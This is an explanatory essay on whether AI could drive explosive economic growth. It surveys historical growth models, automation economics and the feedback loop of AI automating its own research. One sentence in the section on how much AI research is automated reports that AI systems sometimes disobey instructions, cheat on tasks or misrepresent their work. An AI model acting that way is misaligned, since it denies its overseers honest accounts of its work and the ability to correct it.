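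Roodman does not expect infinite output. He concludes that the human economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as explode. He argues that standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. If output can increase every input, including technology, steady growth almost never occurs. This is a good reason not to assume that growth must stay at 3%, but it doesn't make 2047 a credible date for infinite output.

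### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the economy's growth rate has risen in steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) divides the past two million years into three modes, each with a constant growth rate. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and he estimated that it would double every 6.3 years once industry fully dominated. His model differed from the historical data by an average of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve.

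If another growth mode sped growth up by as much as earlier ones had, output would double every one to two weeks. Hanson's revision later that year put the doubling time in days. He thought the change might come within a century and could be abrupt. In his illustration, a new mode barely affects growth in its first two years, but within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If AI caused this change, it would be TAI with a sudden break, but the growth rate would still be finite.

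Hanson's forecast relies on only three transitions between his modes, two from human history and one from the growth of animal brains before humans existed. His preferred model also had industry overtaking the older mode in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% that year, well above the 3.7% average of the preceding two decades. When he tested it on data up to 1900, it predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, but the actual rise was 37-fold. A simpler model that added four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise.

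### Whether the data can tell the curves apart

Many of the early figures are little better than guesses, and Garfinkel's complaint about them applies to both models. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argues that the record offers almost no support for a hyperbolic trend running from the first farmers to the twentieth century. A single jump around the industrial revolution fits at least as well. The datasets he considers best grounded in evidence are at least slightly inconsistent with the hyperbolic trend. If he is right, past acceleration gives much less reason to expect more, because a one-off jump need not be followed by another.

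Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on a draft, agreed that the estimates for 1 to 1500 CE were too noisy to use, but argued that discarding them removes one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration as well as one piece for it. The remaining evidence is that growth was faster after 1500 than before, and accelerated further within the period with the best data. He added that a model with three exponentials has more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola and should fit better even if it is wrong, which weakens Hanson's comparison of errors. He thought the three-exponential model still fit the centuries since 1500 badly.

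Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, as Kremer found, even though any b above 0 leads to infinity. But he found it plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, and thought there was a significant chance that all of them were over. He also pointed out that accelerating in episodes doesn't avoid the mathematical singularity if the episodes continue. After a growth mode that doubles output in days, the next might arrive within days and double it in seconds.

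Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the data. Even Christiano found it plausible that the population estimate for 1 CE is off by a factor of two or more, and an error that large would make the estimate useless for telling a smooth curve from a step. Karnofsky, whose case for explosive growth draws on this history, claims only a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. Christiano and Roodman are right that growth has risen enormously on any account, so a further rise would not be unprecedented. TAI requires only one more large acceleration, which could follow either pattern, but neither pattern is evidence that AI will cause it.

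### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looks for early signs of acceleration in modern American data. He sets the threshold for a singularity at growth above 20% a year, the lower end of Cotra's range, so he is testing for something close to TAI even though he calls it a singularity.

In his model, computers and software keep improving, and their effect on growth depends on how easily they can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering for growth. If it is above 1, production shifts towards computers, which help produce more computers, and the growth rate keeps rising. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed labour force and technology improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive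 after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
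| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital | Rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive |
| Hidden gains from computers, visible as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

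In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Nordhaus extended the recent trend in a straight line and found that capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital pointed to a date more than a century away. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

These results are good evidence that computers had not begun to accelerate the American economy by about 2015. They are weaker evidence about the following decades, because the projections assume the trends will continue at the same pace. AI that could take over many more kinds of work would make it easier to replace labour, and Nordhaus himself sees no reason why the elasticity should stay constant.

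## How AI could raise the rate of economic growth

In Nordhaus's model, growth takes off only if computers can replace labour easily enough, and most economic models of advanced AI share this feature. An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. Korinek describes labour as the bottleneck of the industrial age, much as land was in the farming age. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, stresses that labour used to be accumulable, meaning that more output led to more workers, until higher incomes stopped leading families to have more children. AI that could do people's work would make labour accumulable again, because factories could produce AI workers, some of which could do research.

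### Why growth has been steady

The usual explanation for steady growth is that ideas get harder to find while more and more people look for them. The economist Charles Jones built a growth model on this idea in 1995. A common version of it has the equation

growth of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by TFP, and R is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The constant θ converts research effort into a growth rate. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If λ is lower, they make less than twice as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

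If β is above zero, a constant number of researchers achieves less and less. Technology keeps growing at a steady rate only if research effort grows fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a value of 0.32 for the American economy, taken from Bloom and colleagues (2020). At that value, doubling all the research ever done raises technology by about 25%, and doubling technology requires multiplying that total by almost nine.

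If research effort grows by 4% a year, TFP grows by 1.3% a year. Because capital grows too, output per worker grows by about 1.8% a year, close to the long-run US rate. If research effort stopped growing and λ were 1, TFP growth would fall to 0.15% a year by the time technology had doubled.

Erdil and Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, think this theory fits history fairly well. It explains why growth accelerated early on and why the acceleration ended when population growth slowed in the twentieth century. It also predicts that long-run growth can't be much faster than the fastest population growth, or around 3% a year. But growth theories are hard to test, and Erdil and Besiroglu allow that institutions may matter more than the number of people. In that case, a larger workforce, human or artificial, would raise growth less.

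### Machines that can do every job

Suppose machines could do every job, including building more machines. Each year the economy invests part of its output in new machines, and some of the old ones wear out. Its growth rate is then

growth = (saving rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Suppose people save 30% of output and 5% of the capital stock wears out each year. If capital produces a third of its own value in a year, the economy grows by 5% (0.30 × 1/3 − 0.05). If capital produces its full value in a year, the economy grows by 25%.

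Growth of this kind fades in an economy that still needs workers. When capital earns 30% of income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 23%. Output per unit of capital falls from 0.33 to 0.21, so the same saving rate makes capital grow by only 1.2% a year. If machines do all the work, doubling them doubles output. Output per unit of capital then stays constant, and growth continues at the same rate without new inventions.

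Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth, which Davidson defined as growth above 30% a year. A ratio of one third, roughly that of rich economies today, gives only 5%. Explosive growth also requires machines that are cheap relative to what they produce.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated whether AI workers could be that cheap at 2023 prices. Their best guess was that a human brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they put the cost of that much computing at about $15,000 per AI worker. If each AI worker could do the work of an average American worker, and technology and hardware prices stayed the same, growth would exceed 30% a year as long as people saved at least 20% of output. In the formula above, this means that AI workers and other machines would together produce about one and a half times their own cost every year.

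This result is sensitive to the inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu treated depreciation as negligible, although their cost figure is based on only three years of use per chip. With depreciation at 30% a year, people would have to save 40% of output to reach 30% growth. Some estimates of the brain's computing are ten times higher, which would raise the cost to $150,000 per worker, and growth would then reach 30% only if people saved everything they produced. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial robot cost around $100,000. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost of the same AI worker to one-sixteenth after a decade. Growth of 30% looks possible on these figures, but the brain's computing is poorly known, and the higher estimates would rule out such growth at 2023 prices.

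Demand could also limit growth from AI workers. When a population doubles, output may double without anyone becoming richer, because there are twice as many consumers. AI workers add no consumers, so the extra output has to consist of things that existing people value. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder without new inventions, but they argue that if everyone lived like the wealthiest residents of their own country, output would be orders of magnitude higher with no new technology.

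In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate how an economy might reach full automation. They divide work into very small tasks, which machines take over in order of complexity as computing improves. If automation continues at its traditional pace, output grows by about 2% a year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, growth eventually settles at 18% a year.

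The formula gives the same 18%. In the simulation, a unit of capital produces half its value in a year, 10% of it wears out, and people choose to save 56% of output because machines bring such a high return. Growth is therefore 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18. That saving rate is far above the rate of just over 20% implied by the simulation's starting values. If saving rose only to 30%, growth would be 5%.

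It is hard to know how much people would save in such an economy. Trammell and Korinek (2026, *Annual Review of Economics*) note that people who live off capital currently save more than people who live off wages, so a shift of income from workers to owners could raise saving. But Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that part of today's investment comes out of wages, so rapid automation could shrink the savings that pay for further automation. A collapse in wages could therefore slow automation until it reaches what they call "breakaway", the point at which the income of machines and AI workers can finance further automation by itself.

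The formula also ignores land and other natural resources, which nobody can build more of. Growth eventually stops in a version of Korinek and Suh's model where a resource is fixed and machines never become more productive. Trammell and Korinek let technology improve and assume that natural resources earn 5% of income, slightly more than they do now, while machines earn the other 95%. Output can then grow 20 times as fast as technology. If people remained essential and machines earned a third of income, output would grow only 1.5 times as fast as technology with a constant workforce.

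Full automation might not require a sudden breakthrough in AI. Trammell and Korinek argue that if people can build machines that do all human work at *some* cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying. Better AI would make this happen sooner.

### Machines that also do research

Growth in these examples is fast, at 18% or 25% a year, but constant. It can accelerate if some of the output is also spent on AI researchers, whose ideas raise output further.

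Suppose machines do all the work in factories and laboratories, and the economy doubles their number. Output and research effort both double. With r at 0.32, this extra research eventually raises technology by 25%. Output is then 2.5 times its old level, so each unit of capital produces 25% more. By the growth formula, the economy now grows faster than before, which makes its growth hyperbolic.

The feedback can start before machines do everything. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1% more of everything it can build, and let e be the same figure for research effort. Growth accelerates if

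d + r × e > 1

Today d is around 0.3, capital's share of income. Even if e were as high, the total would be only about 0.4, too low for explosive growth. If machines did all the research, e would be 1, and Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that d would then have to exceed 0.68. They think an economy with AI workers could pass this threshold easily, because estimates of d for labour and capital together are well above it.

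Korinek and Suh prove a similar result for an economy that has automated only some of its production and research tasks. With r at 0.32, automating 80% of production tasks and 63% of research tasks would be enough for this result. But this assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which lets plentiful machine work make up for scarce human work.

Automating research alone would not be enough at these values, since 0.3 + 0.32 is only 0.62. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research would speed up a transformation but might not cause one by itself. They are much more confident that automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research.

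### If some tasks still need people

When tasks are harder to substitute for one another, those that still need people limit growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones analysed this in a 2017 working paper that treats AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, automating research could raise growth or even produce a mathematical singularity under some conditions. But growth can also stay limited when machines do nearly everything, because output then depends on the few essential tasks that improve slowly. This helps explain why growth stayed steady in the past even as economies automated so much work.

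Partial automation can still raise output a great deal. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which machines do some tasks in almost unlimited amounts and people move to the tasks that remain. If f is the share of tasks that still need people and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

If AI automates half of all tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as many workers. That would double output even if no task could substitute for any other (σ = 0), and output would rise further if some substitution were possible.

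| Tasks that still need people | Rise in output, σ = 1/3 | Rise in output, σ = 1/2 | Years of 30% growth this allows, σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8-fold | 4-fold | 5 |
| 25% | 8-fold | 16-fold | 11 |
| 10% | 32-fold | 100-fold | 18 |
| 5% | 89-fold | 400-fold | 23 |

These are one-off gains, so their effect on the growth rate depends on how long they take. A 16-fold rise spread over 50 years adds less than 6% a year. The gains also assume almost unlimited machine work, which is generous. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the number of people in the American labour force.

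The value of σ is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on studies that estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States at 0.45 to 0.87, but individual tasks could be harder to substitute for one another than capital and labour are.

Most of the gains come when few tasks still need people. With σ at 1/2, output rises by 2% when the share of tasks that need people falls from 100% to 99%. It rises by 23% when the share falls from 10% to 9%, and quadruples when it falls from 2% to 1%. If machines took over one percentage point of the original tasks every year, growth from this source would stay below 5% for more than fifty years and exceed 30% only in the last eight years. An economy could therefore automate most of its work without any obvious sign that growth would later accelerate so sharply.

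In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, which gives steady growth of 2%. By the same equation, taking over 5% of the remaining tasks each year would give 10% growth, provided that investment kept up. Growth can therefore speed up a lot in an economy that never reaches full automation, but only if machines take over the remaining tasks much faster than they used to.

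In the same model, workers can stop being scarce while some tasks still need them. At the simulation's starting values, this happens once machines can do 82% of tasks, because the other 18% are too few to occupy everyone. The remaining workers do the same jobs as machines, so wages collapse to what a machine earns, and the economy temporarily behaves as if every task were automated. In one scenario, a burst of automation has this effect but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. By about the ninth year, there is enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages recover.

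Growth also depends on which tasks machines take over. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build machines without human help, but producing consumer goods still requires workers. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer industries is exactly 1 and capital earns 30% of their income, a capital stock growing by 25% a year raises consumption by 7.5% a year. With a lower elasticity, consumption can grow only as fast as workers become more productive. Trammell and Korinek set aside the case where the elasticity is exactly 1 because the result depends so heavily on that value.

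Most of these models take the pace of automation as given. In *GATE* (2025), an interactive model from Epoch AI, that pace depends on computing power and better algorithms, so investment in AI can lead to more automation, more output and more investment. The model includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand the capital stock very quickly. Users choose the parameters, so the results are only as reliable as their assumptions. Anthropic's scenarios through 2030 cover a narrower change, in which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers have to find other occupations.

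### How likely explosive growth is

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They consider explosive growth "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives this century and think any estimate below 20% is unreasonably low. They count a year as explosive only if world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%, so a quick recovery from a disaster would not qualify.

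Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources and slow automation. They judged five unlikely to prevent explosive growth and the other four very unlikely. Unlikely objections can still raise serious doubt together. If each independently had a 10% chance of being right, the chance that all nine were wrong would be only 39%. But they argued that the objections are not independent, partly because several require tasks to be hard to substitute. If tasks are easy to substitute, those objections all fail, which makes explosive growth more likely than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests.

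Their other reason for caution is that the models extrapolate far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. The models agree partly because they share the premise that labour is the one major input nobody can build more of. If AI removes that limit cheaply and completely, very fast growth follows almost automatically from the equations. The models' agreement is much weaker evidence about an economy in which some work still needs people, because growth then depends on σ and on how quickly the last tasks are automated.

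## How AI could speed up research, including AI research

Automating research would not by itself make growth explosive at the returns to research that Erdil and Besiroglu used for the American economy. AI research could be an exception, because it produces AI systems that increasingly do the research themselves. A better system can immediately start work on its successor. If this feedback is strong enough, AI could improve very quickly while most of the economy still depends on people, and the machines that growth models assume could arrive much sooner.

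### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the workforce that does AI research, and this workforce produces better AI systems, which add to it again. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, companies that are trying to automate such research. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less. Some economists reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time.

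They concentrate on software, which includes algorithms, data and code, because a company can use new software almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Better software can also increase the number of AI researchers without new chips. If a new method halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same data centre can run twice as many.

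The workforce of AI researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power than today's systems. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to use all of its computing power for research.

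### When progress accelerates

The idea equation from the previous section shows when the loop would speed up. Let A now stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. If AI does all the research, research effort is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth of A = c × A^λ × A^(−β) = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Better software adds researchers, which raises growth through λ. It also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers growth through β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1.

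Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for how long better software has recently taken to double training efficiency.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
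| 0.7 | 23% longer | 11 years | 29 months |
| 1 | The same | 3.8 years | 4.5 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.2 years | 39 days |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 1.5 years | 11 days |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter | 10 months | 12 hours |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold, so even at r = 0.7 it would improve enormously within 11 years. Progress could also jump when AI systems first replaced a much smaller workforce of human researchers, but with r below 1 it would then slow down again.

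For AI research, Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% interval excludes values below 1 in only one subfield. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If these averages are right and there are no other obstacles, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

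A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress in a year, whereas growth economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r look higher than it is. If r stayed at 1.39 but λ were 1, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

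Other flaws could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although one genius may be able to do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which could bias r in either direction.

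The equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because more researchers help only if they can split the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. But economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows how well they describe a workforce that grows a hundredfold within a few years.

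### Scarce computing power and unfinished automation

AI systems that do research need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training of its models took 10%. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers may have to wait to run experiments. If 1% more researchers add only 0.5% to research effort because the rest comes from experiments, AI progress accelerates only if the returns to research effort as a whole exceed 2.

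Experiments could also come to need more computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient methods would not solve this, because they would improve the largest runs as much as the experiments, and the experiments would still have to grow in proportion. Researchers could avoid the problem if small experiments reliably predicted what works on a large scale. They can already predict some large-scale results this way, but nobody knows how widely the approach will work.

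Some better algorithms also bring large gains only when developers have a lot of computing power. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves results greatly in large training runs but only modestly in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers might therefore invent excellent algorithms that nobody had enough computing power to take advantage of.

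Research that AI can't yet do weakens the loop in a similar way. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and how much the other tasks hold up progress. If a project's tasks must be done one after another, and AI does its share 100 times faster than people, then automating half the tasks makes the project run about twice as fast. Automating 90% makes it run 9 times as fast, and automating 99% about 50 times. As with the automation of the whole economy, most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

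Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to make growth come in spurts. If a model's training consisted of two processes that used equal amounts of computing, and AI could eliminate almost all the computing needed for one of them, training would become almost twice as efficient. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Some tasks also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

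### Loops through chips and the wider economy

AI could get around a chip shortage by helping to design and build more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields of research in which progress in one raises productivity in the others. Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more automated researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so no single field has to sustain the acceleration.

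In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. Tasks that still need people do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. The 5% is strikingly small, but the simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated, which the problems with experiments and incomplete automation make doubtful.

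Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities of about 50% that the software loop could keep progress accelerating by itself, 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. These are judgements that assume AI has already automated the research. The hardware loops look more likely to last but are slower, because factories take years to build and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

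### How long each round takes

In the equation for A, improvement is continuous, but companies improve AI in rounds. They design a system, train it, and use it to help build the next one. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so a doubling in 12 hours, as in the last row of the table, would require a very different way of working.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that whether growth can become infinite depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability stays finite. The same is true of output in Roodman's imaginary economy, which invests once a generation.

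For growth to become infinite, the rounds have to keep getting shorter. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems do research to speed up the chips they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real rounds could become arbitrarily short. He finds it plausible that progress would go through three stages. It would accelerate while machines took over and the rounds got shorter, then continue at a faster but steady exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit.

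Progress could still be extremely fast without a singularity. If each round improved software by 30%, shortening a round from a year to a month would make software about 23 times better after a year, instead of 30% better. Each month would bring as much progress as a year did before, which would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

Ord also cautions that models of this kind mostly describe an explosion of labour. If A is the efficiency of AI software, a higher A means more copies of a researcher who is no cleverer than before. He considers this a lower bound, because AI researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent. But nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence, and some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes on a test becomes infinite when it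 stops making them.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from better software. Progress would keep accelerating if the product is above 1.

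They set the returns to research at 1, because training efficiency, staff numbers and the computing power available for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

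The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, the company's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if those points account for the whole increase, each one raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one input to research. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

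Their margin is not large. They list another estimate, in which software makes AI development ten times as efficient every year instead of three. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

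The 9% is also an average. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest points would each have raised it by well over 15%. AI companies could narrow this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Chan and colleagues also judge that the loop has not reached the threshold but is probably getting close. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues' work, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

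### How much AI research is automated

AI companies publish several measures of automation, but most track the work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Writing code is an important part of AI research, but researchers also have to choose questions, design experiments and decide whether to believe the results.

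Anthropic's broader index tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work by itself under only high-level human supervision. This share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the index depends partly on how well Claude can judge Claude's work. A rising share may not make research much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is consistent with this calculation.

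AI's judgement also shows some signs of improving. When Anthropic compared the research decisions of Claude and human researchers, its Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Chan and colleagues also describe an automated system that came up with its own ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. One of its papers got through peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

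Tests of research skill give mixed results. In recent tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to step in.

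Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of research ideas and whole research projects. Si and colleagues found in 2025 that AI's ideas for AI research scored well against ideas from people. But Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in judging what was worth doing and in carrying it out. Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are a reason not to treat the share of code AI writes as the share of research it can do.

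Workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up also differ. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

### Progress in other fields

Much of AI's recent progress has come in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can quickly grade a model's attempts. AI research shares some of this advantage, since an agent can change a program and measure the result, although the largest experiments take months.

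Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend on feedback that is slower, less reliable or more expensive. Ord thinks performance may level off where there is no clear way to grade answers. In that case, AI software could become far more efficient without AI becoming better than people at every kind of intellectual work.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. The narrow abilities could accelerate by themselves, because only they feed back into improving AI. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, and expect it to bring rapid advances in software and mathematics but slow progress in messier fields. A narrow acceleration might lead to broader abilities later, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make systems learn from far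 fewer examples. Until then, AI could improve at a record pace with little effect on world economic growth.

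## What could keep growth from accelerating

Growth may fail to accelerate because the economy also depends on work that AI can't do. Better design software doesn't get houses built faster when there are too few electricians. Economists call such tasks complements, meaning the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers about future growth to this bottleneck argument.

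### When half of all tasks become free

The formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use for partial automation assumes almost unlimited machine work. A cost index also covers tasks that become cheaper without becoming free. Suppose labour is the only cost and wages stay the same. One unit of output then costs

P = (Σ ω × c^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

where c is the cost of a task, ω is its initial share of spending, and Σ adds up all the tasks. If every task costs 1 at first, P is also 1.

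If half of all tasks become free and σ is 0.5, the sum falls to 0.5 and P falls to 0.5², or 0.25. The same wage then buys four times as much, so output per worker rises fourfold, as in the earlier formula. As σ approaches 0, P approaches 0.5 and output per worker only doubles.

AI is unlikely to make any task free. The table shows how much output per worker rises if the cost of half of all tasks falls by less than 100%.

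| New cost of half of all tasks | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.82-fold | 2.08-fold | 2.31-fold |
| One hundredth | 1.98-fold | 2.55-fold | 3.31-fold |
| Free | 2-fold | 2.69-fold | 4-fold |

With σ at 0.3, cutting the cost of the tasks AI already does to a tenth doubles output, and then making them free adds only another 29%. AI could therefore become vastly better at those tasks without adding much to growth.

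A fourfold rise over ten years is growth of 15% a year, but growth then falls back to the rate at which people get better at the half of the tasks they still do. Erdil and Besiroglu call such a one-off gain a level effect, as opposed to a lasting growth effect. With σ at 0.5, growth could stay at 15% only if AI halved the remaining human tasks every ten years.

### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

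In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study how bottlenecks would affect growth from AI. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They set σ at 0.3, partly based on the history of computing. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

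Jones and Tonetti's account of the past also suggests that growth depends on giving machines new tasks as well as improving the machines. Between 1950 and 2023, machines in American business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. But if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, total factor productivity would have grown at least 87% less, even with machines improving at the same pace. These figures depend on how quickly firms automated tasks, which Jones and Tonetti measured by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool classify lists of tasks. If the true rate was half as high, the machines' advantage could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year.

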